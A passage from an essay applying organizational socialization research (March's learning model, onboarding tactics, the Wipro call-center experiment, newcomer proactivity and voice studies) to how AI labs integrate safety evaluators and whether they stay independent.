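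If people start leaving after Marta has given in, each replacement arrives with random beliefs, like the original members. An average recruit is right about only 1.3 of the four questions, while the person who left was right about three, so turnover lowers members' average knowledge. But a recruit has a 1 in 81 chance of being right about all four, and such a recruit could correct the code. In March's terms, the benefit comes from recruits' diversity, because most of what longer-serving members know is already in the code.

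The odds improve if a lab recruits people for their knowledge, and fall to zero if it hires only people who agree with the code about the fourth question. March made the same point about the full model, in which turnover is a much less useful source of new ideas when recruits resemble the code.

In March's simulations, moderate turnover improved the code when socialization was fast. When socialization was slow, more turnover made the code worse, because people left before they and the organization had learned much from each other. March also simulated a changing world, in which each correct answer had a 2% chance of changing every period. Without turnover, the code improved for a while and then declined until it was no better than chance, because members who all agreed had no way to notice the changes. With 10% of members leaving each period, it stayed moderately accurate. Frontier labs are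 presumably closer to the changing version, because what was true of last year's model may not be true of the next one.

March also found that a mixture of fast and slow learners produced more knowledge than a group in which everyone learned at the same average rate. Before beliefs converged, the slow learners produced most of this gain, but it went mostly to the fast learners, who quickly picked up the improved code. March noted that individuals therefore have no obvious reason to learn slowly, and the Union City ratings suggest they may have a reason not to. Officers who, after seven months, still expected hard work to pay off were in a sense slow learners, and sergeants tended to rate them worse.

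### How far to trust the model

March ran each simulation only 80 times. Chanda, Ray and McKelvey (2018), in *The Continuum Conception of Exploration and Exploitation*, rebuilt the model from his description and ran it 10,000 times. They confirmed that slower socialization led to more knowledge, and that a mixture of learners did better than a uniform group. They later obtained March's original program and found steps that his article hadn't mentioned, but leaving these out changed the results only slightly.

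They also found a condition that reverses the main result. They replaced 15% of each member's starting beliefs with wrong answers, which left members right about roughly 28% of the questions and wrong about 43%. The code then picked up many errors in the first two periods, because it had so few correct answers that members who were barely more accurate still qualified to shape it. The longer members spent learning from this code, the more of their own correct beliefs they lost. Fast socialization now did better than slow, though the organizations ended up with less than 40% of the answers right, compared with more than 70% in the standard version.

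So slow socialization is useful only if newcomers bring enough good information. They probably do when a lab hires experienced security engineers to test models for hacking skills. It is less certain that they do on questions where the whole field may be wrong, such as how a model far more capable than its evaluators would behave.

In *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, Rodan (2005) extended March's model and again found that low turnover helps and partly offsets the harm from fast socialization. Members in March's model never learn directly from one another, so a mentor like Daniel could appear only as someone who repeats the code. Other researchers changed who learns from whom. Chanda and colleagues describe a version by Fang, Lee and Schilling with no code, in which people learned from each other in partly isolated groups. Performance was highest with a moderate number of links between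 the groups, so some separation seems to protect useful differences even when people learn from colleagues.

A more serious problem is that March's code learns only from people who know more than it does. A lab can't identify those people by checking their beliefs against the right answers, so it has to rely on managers' judgment, and managers may judge people partly by how well they fit in. In Union City, recruits' academy rankings had almost no correlation with their sergeants' ratings (+.02), so either at least one was a poor measure of police ability or the two measured quite different things. If Marta's managers take her disagreement as a sign that she hasn't yet understood the job, the code won't learn from her, however slowly she changes her mind.

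The model also assumes that questions have correct answers. Whether a test understates a danger does have one, but whether a lab should accept that danger to stay ahead of its competitors is partly a matter of values. Slow socialization might preserve disagreement about that too, but the simulation can't show that the lab would end up closer to the truth.

### When the mentor is a dissenter

Serial socialization can also pass on dissent. Suppose Daniel thinks the lab launches models too quickly. Marta then learns to object in the same way she learned to stay out of launch decisions. She copies reports that end with a recommendation, Daniel restores the stronger wording when she softens one, and he tells her about a launch he managed to delay.

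Something similar happened in Union City. The department pressed its officers to produce, but the veteran told recruits to forget the academy and take it easy. The recruits who listened to him acted as custodians of the patrolmen's norms at the expense of the official ones. The effect of learning from an incumbent therefore depends on which norms the incumbent holds, and the incumbent closest to an embedded safety researcher may not be a safety researcher.

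A tradition of dissent may also be harder to sustain than a tradition of silence. *Tradition in Organizations* proposes that researchers explain why traditions last or change by studying the perspectives, interests and power of the people who maintain them. Daniel has the perspective to maintain a tradition of dissent, but he may lack the power. If managers hold back evaluators who write strong recommendations, Marta has to choose between his approval and theirs, and she will probably choose theirs once he leaves. But if the tests keep finding serious problems, each new evaluator will see reasons to object, and the tradition will depend less on Daniel.

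Even if the tradition survives, Marta may only be copying Daniel when she objects. In March's model, her agreement would still make the code more likely to adopt their answer. If both knew more than the code and *p*₂ were 0.5, the chance of adoption in a given period would rise from 50% with Daniel alone to 75% with both. But the lab would be counting one person's reasoning twice. Marta would give a better sign of thinking for herself if she told Daniel in a report that a model he wanted to delay was safe to launch.

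## Affirming or stripping away who the newcomer was

Before Marta met Daniel, she had published a sharp criticism of the lab's tests and was known for it in her field. The last of the six pairs of tactics in Van Maanen and Schein's theory, investiture and divestiture, concerns how an organization treats the identity a newcomer already has. Investiture affirms that identity, while divestiture strips part of it away.

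The definitions depend on what happens to the newcomer's traits, not on how pleasant the experience is. A drill sergeant can like the recruits and still strip away their old traits. A company that ignores a new programmer leaves her habits alone but doesn't affirm them.

### Two predictions about praise

Van Maanen and Schein expected affirmation to free newcomers to try their own ideas, while Jones expected it to make them complacent. He thought disapproval would lead newcomers to question what was going on around them.

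Both predictions leave out what the praise is for. Marta's manager praises her skill at spotting flawed tests. That could make her bolder about spotting them and also content with a job in which she does nothing else. Van Maanen and Schein would then be right about how she does her job, and Jones about whether she questions its purpose. But Jones's data fit this explanation badly, because his orientation scale mostly counted changes of method, and newcomers who reported more investiture also reported fewer of those changes. However, his questionnaire may not have measured investiture at all.

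### What Jones's questionnaire recorded

Jones measured this pair with five statements. Two concern kindness: nearly all the newcomer's colleagues have supported her personally, and they have gone out of their way to help her adjust. A third is that experienced members kept her at a distance until she conformed. Only the other two deal directly with what she brought with her: the organization made her feel her skills were very important, and she had to change her attitudes and values to be accepted.

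Suppose each answer runs from one to seven, with the unfavorable statements scored in reverse. A friendly lab helps Marta with everything, never keeps her at a distance, takes a moderate interest in her skills and expects her to adopt its values completely. She scores 7, 7, 7, 4 and 1, an average of 5.2. A colder lab tells her that her skills are vital and doesn't ask her to change, but her colleagues keep their distance and let her eat lunch alone. She scores 1, 1, 1, 7 and 7, an average of 3.4. The lab that replaced her values therefore gets the higher investiture score.

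Jones's correlation of −.30 between investiture and innovation may therefore largely reflect friendliness. That would still matter, because a safety hire who likes their colleagues for being kind may find it harder to oppose them or tell them they are doing something badly.

Later researchers disagreed about what divestiture, the opposite of investiture, meant. According to Kuang, some treated it as discouragement, some as neglect until the newcomer fitted in, and others as the organization's effort to build a new self-image for her. Ashforth and Saks refined the investiture measure for their survey of business graduates. With it, structured onboarding as a whole was still associated with less innovation, as Jones had found, but that result combines all six tactics, so the other five could account for it. The next year, the same two researchers published work that Kuang cites as evidence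 that investiture doesn't reliably go along with the other structured tactics, which weakens the case for grouping it with them.

Cable, Gino and Staats (2013), in *Breaking Them In or Revealing Their Best?*, argue more broadly that Jones's scale equated individualized socialization with no socialization at all, meaning no training, no information about what comes next and no mentor. On their reading, thirty years of surveys had compared employers that made an effort with newcomers to employers that didn't. The scale had no way to record that an employer worked hard to bring out what was distinctive about each person.

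### An hour on the first day

Cable and colleagues tried to make Wipro BPO such an employer for an hour. The Indian company handles telephone and chat support for other firms, such as helping callers buy airline tickets or set up printers. In that industry, 50% to 70% of staff typically left each year. New agents arrived in batches of 15 to 25, and between November 2010 and January 2011 the researchers assigned batches to different first-day sessions.

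In the individual-identity session, a senior leader talked for fifteen minutes about how working at Wipro would let the agents express themselves. The agents then imagined being adrift in a life raft and ranked fifteen items by usefulness. Working alone, they wrote down three words that described them, what was unique about them at their best, and how they could repeat that behavior in the new job. Finally, they introduced these "best selves" to their future work group and received two sweatshirts and a badge with their own names on them.

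The company-identity session also lasted an hour. A leader and a star employee explained why Wipro was an outstanding organization, and the agents wrote about why they were proud to join and discussed their answers. Their sweatshirts and badges carried the company's name. A third group had only the usual introduction, which focused on skills. All three groups then had weeks of the same training.

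| Group | Agents | Share who had left after about seven months, compared with the individual-identity group |
|---|---|---|
| Individual identity | 96 | – |
| Company identity | 101 | 27% higher |
| Usual introduction | 408 | 47% higher |

Cable and colleagues also estimated how quickly agents left, adjusting for age, sex, experience, location and the customer they served. Compared with agents in the individual-identity group, those in the company-identity group left at about 1.9 times the rate, and those given the usual introduction at about 2.2 times. The hour on company pride made no detectable difference to how quickly agents left, compared with the usual introduction.

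The results for customer satisfaction were less clear. Wipro supplied scores for only one customer account, where the average was 61%. Agents from the individual-identity session scored higher than those given the usual introduction, but not detectably higher than those who had heard about the company's achievements.

These effects are large for a one-hour session and two sweatshirts, and there are reasons for caution. The 96 agents in the individual-identity group probably came from four to six batches, since each batch had 15 to 25 people. With so few batches and no script for the leaders, one gifted speaker or one batch that got along well could have influenced the result. The statistical tests allowed for similarities among agents serving the same customer, but such adjustments are unreliable with only four customers. Besides affirming newcomers, the session had them tell their future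 colleagues something personal on the first day, so they may have stayed because they had made friends.

### Who handled the data

Harvard Business School concluded in 2023 that Francesca Gino, one of the three researchers, had committed research misconduct in other papers, which she denies. Cable and Staats have both posted entries about this paper on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators disclose where the data in their joint papers came from.

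Cable and Staats both answered that Gino had no part in collecting the data at Wipro. Staats led the data collection and analysis. In a November 2023 message, Cable wrote that the researchers had the field data and that the results had replicated, presumably meaning that the same analysis of the same data gave the same answers. A confidentiality agreement with Wipro prevents the researchers from publishing the data, so outsiders can't repeat the check.

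The paper's second study was a laboratory experiment with 175 students at an American university, who joined a temporary research team and went through similar sessions. Gino led the data collection and analysis. Cable and Staats both said they had never had access to the raw data. Cable doesn't have what he would need to reproduce the published results, and Staats wasn't sure whether he himself did.

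Neither disclosure alleges that anything is wrong with the laboratory data, but it seems wise to put no weight on those data until somebody can examine them. Without them, the paper has a promising result about retention from the call center but no tested explanation for it. Only the students in the laboratory answered questions about whether they could be themselves at work, and only their answers connected the session to what they did afterward. The laboratory study was also the only one that tested, and appeared to rule out, the possibility that participants had simply come to like their teammates.

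### What staying does and doesn't tell a lab

The experiment can't settle the dispute between Jones and his predecessors, because both theories predict that affirmed newcomers will stay. An agent might stay because she feels free to do the job her own way, or because she has become comfortable and stopped thinking about it. Cable and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure role innovation, and they suggest that future studies look at new ideas, behavior in meetings and willingness to take risks. They also didn't record whether affirmed agents were more likely to tell a supervisor that a procedure was bad or that Wipro was in the wrong business.

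So retention is not clearly a success for a lab. If affirmation keeps Marta there for five years instead of two, the lab gains three more years of an experienced evaluator's work, but she may not keep criticizing it during that time.

The experiment shows that structure and individuality can go together. The session about best selves was collective and formal, since a whole batch attended it before starting work. Jones would have placed it at the institutionalized end, next to the session about company pride. Yet newcomers heard nearly opposite things in the two sessions about what the company wanted from them, and they left at different rates. A lab that wants independent evaluators can therefore keep its induction course. It could use an hour of the course to ask each newcomer what she had noticed in earlier work that people at the lab might be missing, and to have her tell the team.

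It is uncertain whether the result would transfer to a lab. The agents worked mostly on their own and had fairly little status, and Cable and colleagues saw arguments both ways about high-status employees. A well-paid researcher may be so used to hearing about her strengths that another hour of it has no effect, but she also has more freedom to rearrange her job around them. Cable and colleagues also expected the approach to work better where people feel safe to speak, since expressing oneself appears riskier than conforming. If so, affirmation would help least at labs where people don't feel safe to speak, though those labs need it most.

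### Affirming part of a person

Call-center workers in India often have to adopt a Western accent and attitude, so a company can invite an agent to be herself in the first hour and still ask her to change how she speaks in the second week.

Kuang defined divestiture more mildly, as instilling attitudes and values that match the organization's, so that she could measure affirmation and reshaping separately. A company that prizes initiative could teach all newcomers to show it (divestiture) and also tell each of them how their own character might help them do so (investiture). Kuang expected newcomers who got a lot of both to feel most included. In her second study, however, investiture increased the feeling of inclusion, and divestiture had no further effect that she could detect. Feeling included in turn predicted job satisfaction and attachment to the job.

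An employer might want the mixture for reasons other than inclusion. In *Normalization* (2025), Ashforth describes how organizations get raw recruits to dispose of bombs, slaughter animals or live at polar research stations. He argues that they make the extraordinary seem more ordinary. The organization selects promising people and surrounds them with others who share its norms, which he calls a social cocoon. It gives them an ideology that explains why the work makes sense. It then combines divestiture with investiture, and gradual exposure with sudden immersion, while making the work routine and helping people cope with the stress.

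In a bomb-disposal unit, for example, instructors might break a recruit's habit of hurrying and praise her steady hands. This strips away one part of who she was and affirms another, and both make her better at the job. The praise may also make the loss easier to accept, because it comes from the people who demanded the change.

Much the same could happen to a safety hire. Imagine Marta watching a model break into a practice network modeled on a hospital's. She can't sleep after the first time, but by the thirtieth she is annoyed that the log file is in the wrong format. Some of this adjustment is necessary, since an evaluator who panicked at every result would be useless. But her alarm was also information. If the thirtieth model is much more capable than the first and she reacts less to it, routine has weakened the judgment the lab hired her for. Ashforth notes that people adjust in largely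 the same way whether the ends are good or bad, so an organization can't tell from how smoothly they adjust whether they should.

His account is an argument about mechanisms, and it starts from jobs more extreme than software testing. Evaluators go home at night and can read what the lab's critics write, so their cocoon is incomplete and may not have much effect.

### When an academic joins

Suppose a lab hires Ruth, a university researcher who studies how models deceive people. It gives her a team, more computing power than her department ever had and warm praise for her work. It also requires her to get approval before publishing and to keep what she learns about unreleased models confidential.

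The lab has affirmed Ruth's skill, but being an academic also meant deciding for herself when a result was ready and then having strangers with no stake in it try to find fault with it. If her best work now circulates only inside the company, only people who share her employer can judge it. This can be divestiture even if nobody intended it. The company may have excellent reasons for its rules, such as keeping a method of attack from people who would use it.

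Confidentiality can also limit who Ruth talks to about her work. She still has dinner with her old department, but she can't tell them about the result that worried her on Tuesday. Only her colleagues at the lab can discuss it with her. Over a year or two, she may come to see their reactions as the natural ones because she hears no others.

There is at least as good a case that Ruth will stay independent. She spent fifteen years forming habits such as asking for a control group before she joined the lab, and habits that old don't usually disappear within a year. Her old colleagues will still judge her if she puts her name to a weak safety report. If a university would take her back, she has less to lose by objecting than someone whose whole career has been at AI companies. She can now examine models that outsiders can only guess about, so her criticisms may be fewer but better informed. The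 praise should also help, according to Van Maanen and Schein's theory, because it shows her that the lab wants the researcher she already was.

The studies of affirmation followed business graduates, call-center agents and other ordinary newcomers, not academics who joined companies they had studied or criticized, so they don't show which of these forces is usually stronger. Ruth's publications wouldn't answer the question either, since she may not be allowed to publish what she thinks. A researcher would have to interview her in confidence, preferably asking the same questions before she joined, a year later and after she left.

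### "Our critic"

Marta's position is different because the lab affirms her criticism itself. Her manager introduces her to visitors as "our critic". Kuang draws on a scheme that distinguishes how much a group values what is distinctive about someone from how much it treats her as one of its own. Being valued in this way without being treated as an insider is called differentiation. The term was meant to describe employees whose unusual background the company considers useful but who never quite become insiders.

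If that is what happens to Marta, the title could leave her with very little influence, even though she expresses her identity every week. Colleagues who are used to her objecting may discount her objections. Executives could also come to see doubt as her job and feel less need to have doubts themselves.

But the title also means that Marta needs less courage than other newcomers to say that a test is poor, because her manager told everyone she was there to do that. If "our critic" has nothing to say about a launch, somebody may even ask why. Kuang's results give some support to this more hopeful view, since the newcomers she studied felt more included when others affirmed what was unique about them. However, a newcomer can feel included and still be unable to change a decision. One sign of real influence would be that people ask for Marta's opinion on matters she has never criticized.

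### Hiring people who need no changing

In a 1983 paper, Van Maanen described organizations that recruit people whose habits already suit the organization. Earlier schools and employers have shaped these recruits, so the new employer can welcome them as they are.

Cable and colleagues expect sessions about personal identity and company identity to have more similar results the better newcomers already fit the organization. A newcomer who fits well will, when asked what she believes, give roughly the answer that the company would have given her. The same would hold for a lab that first took people on as research fellows and then offered jobs to those who had fitted in.

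Whether hiring a public critic avoids this depends on what she criticized. Marta attacked the lab's tests because she wanted better ones. Someone with that complaint could also believe that the lab should exist and should build the next model soon. The lab could hire a dozen people like her, affirm every one of them, and still never employ anyone who thought it should stop.

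## What newcomers do for themselves

So far, other people, mainly Daniel and her manager, have arranged most of what happens to Marta. Researchers who use Van Maanen and Schein's theory tend to study newcomers the same way, recording what an employer did and then how the newcomers turned out. By the late 1980s, critics were objecting that this made newcomers look passive. *Predictors and Outcomes of Proactivity in the Socialization Process* (Wanberg and Kammeyer-Mueller, 2000) cites a 1989 argument by Bell and Staw that people's own initiative is a key explanation of behavior in organizations. It adds that studying initiative is useful in practice because no employer can tell newcomers everything they need to know.

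The theory allows for newcomers who redefine their jobs, so the objection is a little unfair. But the theory treats their initiative mostly as a result of how the organization handled them, which doesn't explain why two people often come out of the same onboarding behaving differently. If newcomers shape their own early experience, a safety hire might stay independent even at a lab whose onboarding pushes her to conform. That probably depends on the kind of initiative she takes.

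### Five kinds of initiative

*Proactivity during organizational entry* (Ashford and Black, 1996) examined what newcomers do to feel more in control of a new job. Later researchers have largely kept its list of behaviors.

Information seeking means looking for facts about the job and the organization, as when Marta asks Daniel how to reset the practice network. Feedback seeking means asking how well one is doing, as when she asks her manager whether her last report was clear. Relationship building means starting social contact at work, as when she joins the engineers who train the models at lunch.

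Positive framing means deliberately looking at a situation in a better light. A newcomer might tell herself, for example, that a report the executives ignored was a chance to learn how they make decisions. Job-change negotiation means trying to get the job's requirements changed to suit her better. Marta would be doing this if she asked to choose which models she tests.

Ashford and Black followed MBA graduates and found that those with a stronger desire for control did more of six things newcomers do for themselves, including negotiating changes to their jobs. This is a little hard to reconcile with their 1995 finding that people who wanted control changed themselves more but not their jobs. Perhaps those people asked for changes and didn't get them. People can also feel in control without changing anything at work, for example through positive framing.

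Crant (2000) separates initiative within a job, such as seeking feedback, from efforts to redefine the job. Four of the five behaviors are mostly initiative within a job. Only job-change negotiation is an attempt to alter the role, and the newcomer may only want different hours.

### What the behaviors go with

In Morrison's well-known 1993 study of newly recruited staff accountants, those who sought more information and feedback were better integrated into their work groups, according to Wanberg and Kammeyer-Mueller. It is less clear that asking questions taught them much about the job. *Example Code of Meta-Analyses Syntax in R*, a supplement to a later meta-analysis, lists correlations in Morrison's data of .05 between information seeking and role clarity and .06 between information seeking and task mastery. The study had fewer than 150 accountants, too few to distinguish either correlation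 from zero.

Wanberg and Kammeyer-Mueller wanted a less selective sample than new graduates, so in 1997 they recruited unemployed people at 33 job centers across Minnesota. They then surveyed 181 who had found work, on average about three months into the new job. These newcomers were 20 to 67 years old and ranged from managers to construction workers.

Newcomers who built more relationships tended to get along better with coworkers, understand their role better, be more satisfied with the job and be less inclined to quit. Feedback seeking was linked to satisfaction and to staying, although only 22 of the 118 people who answered the final survey had left. Positive framing was linked only to satisfaction. Information seeking was linked to none of the five outcomes once the researchers had accounted for the other behaviors and for features of the job, such as how easily newcomers could talk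 to colleagues. Newcomers reported their behavior and most of the outcomes in the same questionnaire, so people who already felt welcome may have socialized more as a result.

The meta-analysis by Bauer and colleagues covers many more newcomers and reports more favorable results for information seeking. It divides social contact into three behaviors. One of these, networking, usually means getting to know people elsewhere in the company.

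| Behavior | Correlation with social acceptance | With role clarity | With task mastery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive framing | .49 | .46 | .39 |
| General socializing | .38 | .25 | .29 |
| Feedback seeking | .32 | .21 | .25 |
| Building relationships | .31 | .20 | .24 |
| Networking | .26 | .22 | .23 |
| Information seeking | .25 | .23 | .19 |
| Job-change negotiation | .18 | .09 (not detectable) | .13 (not detectable) |

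Positive framing ranks highest, but each of its figures is based on only three samples and little more than 500 people. The true average correlation between positive framing and social acceptance could be anywhere from .24 to .68. Its correlation with role clarity was .60 in more collectivist countries and .13 in individualistic ones such as the United States. With only three samples, at least one of those two figures must come from a single sample, so I would not build an onboarding program on the difference.

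Positive framing also seems at odds with a safety hire's job, which is to notice threats. One survey item measures whether newcomers tried to see their situation "as an opportunity rather than a threat". The item concerns Marta's own position, not the models, so she could well treat Daniel's corrections as an opportunity and still treat a dangerous test result as dangerous. But someone who gets used to finding the good side of being overruled may stop minding it after a year.

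*The effects of newcomer proactive behaviours on socialization outcomes* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2022) pooled earlier research on proactivity. According to Bauer and colleagues, it found that seeking information and feedback was associated mainly with role clarity and task mastery, while relationship building was associated mainly with social integration. Bauer and colleagues' own results divide less neatly. Once they accounted for the other influences in their model, information seeking still predicted social acceptance (.11) but no longer detectably predicted clarity or mastery.

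Asking a question may therefore do more for a newcomer's standing than for her knowledge. When Marta asks Daniel how he would run a test, she also shows him that she values his experience. Ashforth, Sluss and Saks (2007) offer some support for this in *Socialization tactics, proactive behavior, and newcomer learning*, which surveyed 150 business and engineering graduates during their first seven months at work. Graduates who had more structured onboarding tended to learn more, as did those who were more proactive. Both groups also tended to adjust better, even after the researchers accounted for what they had learned. The researchers concluded that the way newcomers enter an organization has symbolic as well as practical value.

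### Fitting in faster

All these studies measure success mainly by how well newcomers settle in. Wanberg and Kammeyer-Mueller start from a definition of socialization in which the newcomer "generally accepts the established ways of a particular organization". By that definition, a newcomer who asks questions, socializes and stays positive until she agrees with everyone is very successful.

Their information-seeking scale shows the problem. Its eight items cover things like procedures, priorities, equipment and the quality of work. Marta would score highly if she kept asking Daniel which results belong in a report, but she might not score at all for asking why reports never recommend delaying a launch, even though that question is more likely to lead her to change the reports.

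Newcomers who ask more questions could come to agree with their colleagues sooner, even if nobody puts more pressure on them. Suppose Marta believes that the lab's tests miss an important danger, her colleagues disagree, and each conversation with one of them about it has a 10% chance of persuading her to drop her view. If she has one such conversation a week, there is a 35% chance that she still holds the view after ten weeks, compared with 4% if she has three a week.

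Now suppose Marta also talks once a week to a former colleague outside the lab. If she has changed her mind, each of these talks has a 10% chance of changing it back. In the long run, she would hold her original view about half the time with one conversation a week inside the lab, and about a quarter of the time with three. These odds are invented, and real arguments don't have a fixed chance of succeeding. If her original view is wrong, talking to her former colleague also keeps her wrong for longer.

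The surveys provide little information about ties outside the company. Wanberg and Kammeyer-Mueller asked about getting to know coworkers and going to office lunches and parties, and even networking, as researchers usually measure it, covers only contacts within the company. A newcomer who has lunch with the legal department may hear objections that her own team never makes, but they still come from people who work for the same employer.

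Relationships with colleagues can also help someone change a role later. If Marta wants evaluators to have a veto, she will need allies, and people are more likely to back a colleague they know. The risk is that she will stop wanting the veto by the time she has enough support to get it.

### Whether initiative can offset structured onboarding

Newcomers seem to take more initiative where the employer does more for them. In the supplement's pooled results, structured onboarding correlated with proactive behavior at .39 among people in their first jobs and at .29 among those with work experience.

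A structured program probably gives newcomers more people to ask and more chances to ask them. Weatherly's 1999 survey of 186 newcomers, listed in the supplement, fits this explanation. Of the six tactics, serial onboarding correlated most strongly with information seeking (.24), while investiture had almost no correlation with it (.02). The Minnesota newcomers also sought more information when they worked near other people and could talk to them.

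But the graduates Ashforth and Saks surveyed made fewer attempts to change their roles when their onboarding was more structured, and such attempts are close to what Ashford and Black call job-change negotiation. Together, the results suggest that newcomers with more structured onboarding take more of the initiative that helps them fit in and less of the kind that could offset the custodial effect of that structure. This is an inference, because the two findings come from different people and questionnaires, but it would explain how a lab's newcomers could ask many questions and still change nothing.

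*Sculptures or Sculptors?*, a meta-analysis of 77 studies, found that what organizations did affected socialization outcomes more than newcomers' own proactivity did, though proactivity mattered relatively more in recent studies. The gap may be smaller than this suggests, because the supplement reports signs that studies finding a weak link between onboarding tactics and learning were missing from the literature. Correcting for this gave a correlation of .28, compared with .29 for proactive behavior.

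So a newcomer who gets little help can probably make up much of the difference in learning by her own efforts. Whether she could keep her independence after a great deal of help is a separate question. To answer it, researchers would need to test whether, among people who had gone through the same structured program, the more proactive ones changed their roles more. Wanberg and Kammeyer-Mueller's survey can't answer it because they didn't measure role innovation.

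### Who can afford to ask for a different job

Job-change negotiation is the most promising of the five behaviors for a safety hire who wants to change her role, but newcomers rarely do it. Wanberg and Kammeyer-Mueller left it out of their study because Ashford and Black had found it to be rare.

Those who do negotiate don't seem to suffer for it on average. Bauer and colleagues found that negotiating correlated with social acceptance at .38 in more collectivist countries and .08 in individualistic ones, which suggests that American newcomers neither gain nor lose much acceptance by negotiating. However, people mostly ask for things they expect to get. The newcomers whose managers would have resented the request probably kept quiet, which makes negotiating look safer than it is.

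A newcomer's bargaining position should matter a great deal here, but the Minnesota study offers only indirect evidence. People in more skilled jobs reported more of all four behaviors it covered. The study didn't record who had another job offer or who was known outside the firm.

Ruth, the university researcher, has the strongest position, especially before she signs. She can make choosing her own research questions a condition of joining, and stay where she is if the lab refuses. Marta has less power, but because of her published criticism, people outside the lab would notice if she left after six months. A graduate in a first job, whose visa may depend on keeping it, has neither advantage. Schein's point about golden handcuffs applies here too, but a person can also be tied to a job by having too little money.

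It also matters who the other offers come from. If Marta could move to either of two rival labs, she can safely press for a better test suite or a say in launches, because the rivals would still want to hire her. They would be less willing if she had told her employer to stop building more capable models, since they are building them too. An offer from a university or a government institute would protect her better in that argument, though she would probably have to take a pay cut.

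People with this kind of security are often the most confident, and Jones found that structured onboarding had less influence on confident newcomers. The graduate may need to negotiate most but is in the worst position to try. If Ruth asks to choose which models she tests, her manager is likely to call it leadership, but the manager may take the same request from the graduate as a sign that he hasn't understood the job yet.

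## Whether well-integrated newcomers raise fewer warnings

Surveys of role innovation cover newcomers' attempts to change their own duties, such as a safety hire asking for a different job. They mostly miss whether she tells other people when something is wrong, which the lab also needs her to do.

Researchers call this kind of speaking up "voice." It measures challenge more closely than role innovation does because it includes what a person says about other people's work and decisions. Sijbom and Koen (2021), in *Psychometric Validation of the Dutch Version of the Promotive and Prohibitive Voice Scale*, separate suggestions for improvement (promotive voice) from warnings about problems, harms or failures (prohibitive voice). Marta's proposal for a harder test suite is promotive, and her warning that the current suite makes a dangerous model look safe is prohibitive, even if she puts both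 in the same email.

Among 121 employees of Dutch consultancies, scores for making suggestions and for raising problems correlated at .48. People who make a lot of suggestions therefore tend to raise more problems too, but many people mainly do one or the other. Warnings are usually riskier for the speaker, since pointing out a problem implies that somebody caused it or failed to notice it.

Silence means deliberately withholding ideas or concerns from people who might act on them, so someone who says nothing because they have no concerns isn't silent in this sense. An employee can also raise three problems at a meeting but withhold a fourth because it involves her manager's favorite project. A lab that counted her warnings would think she was speaking freely.

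### The first eight months

Reissner, Guenter and de Jong (2024), in *Exploring newcomer voice and silence dynamics*, surveyed 198 newcomers four times to see how their voice and silence changed. According to a summary by Psych Safety, a website about speaking up at work, the surveys covered the newcomers' first seven to eight months in the job, and only 89 people answered the last one.

Newcomers made suggestions at about the same rate throughout. The researchers confirmed this with an equivalence test, which checks whether any change is too small to matter. Warnings rose steadily. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, newcomers stayed silent about problems as often as before, so they became more willing to raise some problems without becoming less likely to hold others back.

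Better socialized newcomers offered more suggestions at every stage, but their warnings rose more slowly than other newcomers' did. *How Voice and Silence Develop in Newcomers* (2021), an earlier conference paper on the same study, defines socialization as how far newcomers understand and adjust to the organization's norms, goals and values. Different onboarding methods could produce that result. Marta could get there through a two-week course or through six months beside Daniel, so the finding doesn't show which tactics a lab should avoid.

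A slower rise also may not mean fewer warnings. Suppose newcomers rate how often they raise problems on a scale from one to five. The better socialized start at 3.4 and gain 0.02 a month, while the others start at 3.0 and gain 0.06. After eight months, the better socialized are still ahead, at 3.56 to 3.48, and the others don't catch up until month ten. If both groups had started at 3.0, the better socialized would have fallen behind at once. People who start high on a five-point scale also have less room to rise, which could explain some of the difference in how fast the groups rise.

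Reissner and colleagues suggest that newcomers who learn how a workplace operates also learn the risks of challenging it. On this view, well-socialized newcomers are cautious because they understand a risk that others still underestimate, not because they are timid.

Marta may instead have learned which problems are real. In her second week, she might report that a model has obtained customers' passwords, and Daniel might explain that they are fakes planted for the test. If she sees the same thing in month six and doesn't report it, the lab loses nothing. The lab can't tell from a count of warnings whether she has learned this or is afraid to speak up. To find out, it could ask newcomers in confidence which concerns they had raised and which they had kept to themselves, then have experienced reviewers judge a year later which were sound.

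The researchers tentatively suggest that the level of silence stays steady because people form unspoken rules early about what is unsafe to say, and later experience does little to change them. Marta could form such a rule in her first month from Daniel's story about the evaluator who ended up on billing software. She might then raise dozens of problems with her manager and never take one higher.

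This evidence is fairly thin. More than half the newcomers had stopped answering by the last survey, and if those who dropped out included people whose warnings had gone badly, the remaining answers would make speaking up look easier than it was. The newcomers came from an online panel and rated their own behavior, so self-image could inflate the link with suggestions, though it less obviously explains the slower rise in warnings. The researchers reported only partial support for the idea that socialization affects how voice and silence change.

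### New employees in Beijing

*Institutionalized socialization tactics as predictors of voice behavior among new employees* (2017), by contrast, found that newcomers who had more structured onboarding tended to be better adjusted and to speak up more. It surveyed 221 new employees in Beijing, with measurements at different times. It also examined whether structured onboarding led people to speak up more by helping them adjust.

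This is plausible, because a newcomer who knows what her job is, can do it and gets along with her colleagues is well placed to say something useful. If the Beijing result applied to warnings, dropping an induction program to protect new hires' independence might make them less likely to challenge their lab.

But the study may not tell us much about warnings, because its abstract presents voice mainly as a source of creative ideas and gives no separate result for problems. Other researchers have also defined voice narrowly. *An integrative systematic review of employee silence and voice in healthcare* covered 76 studies. Six used an older scale that treats speaking up as making suggestions, and another six used the scale that separates suggestions from warnings. If the Beijing employees were mostly reporting suggestions, the result agrees with Reissner's, where better-socialized newcomers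 also made more suggestions.

Maastricht University's *PhD Defence Tim Alexander Reissner*, a summary of Reissner's dissertation, describes another study of how organizational support affects newcomers. Where organizations encouraged innovation, newcomers were more likely to share ideas, but they might not speak up about problems they noticed. A lab that prizes new ideas could therefore receive many proposals from its new evaluators and mistakenly conclude that they also feel free to criticize.

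### Whether newcomers feel safe

People are more likely to raise a problem if they don't expect to suffer for it. Psychological safety is the sense that one can ask questions, admit mistakes or voice concerns at little personal risk. *Paradise Lost (and Restored?)* (Bransby, Kerrissey and Edmondson, 2025) found that health care workers in their first year reported more psychological safety than longer-serving colleagues, but that theirs fell as they stayed and they lost that advantage. The study used data on more than 10,000 workers, which CIPD, a professional body for human resources, says came from the United States between 2017 and 2021.

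The proposed explanation is that newcomers get a grace period. Colleagues don't expect a new nurse to know everything, so she can ask why the ward stores two similar drugs side by side without seeming foolish or hostile. If she asks two years later, they may think she has been inattentive or is accusing them of it.

The survey years included the start of the pandemic, when a worker who had joined in 2018 was entering their third year. The pandemic could have made the decline look steeper, but it doesn't obviously explain why newcomers felt safer than their colleagues.

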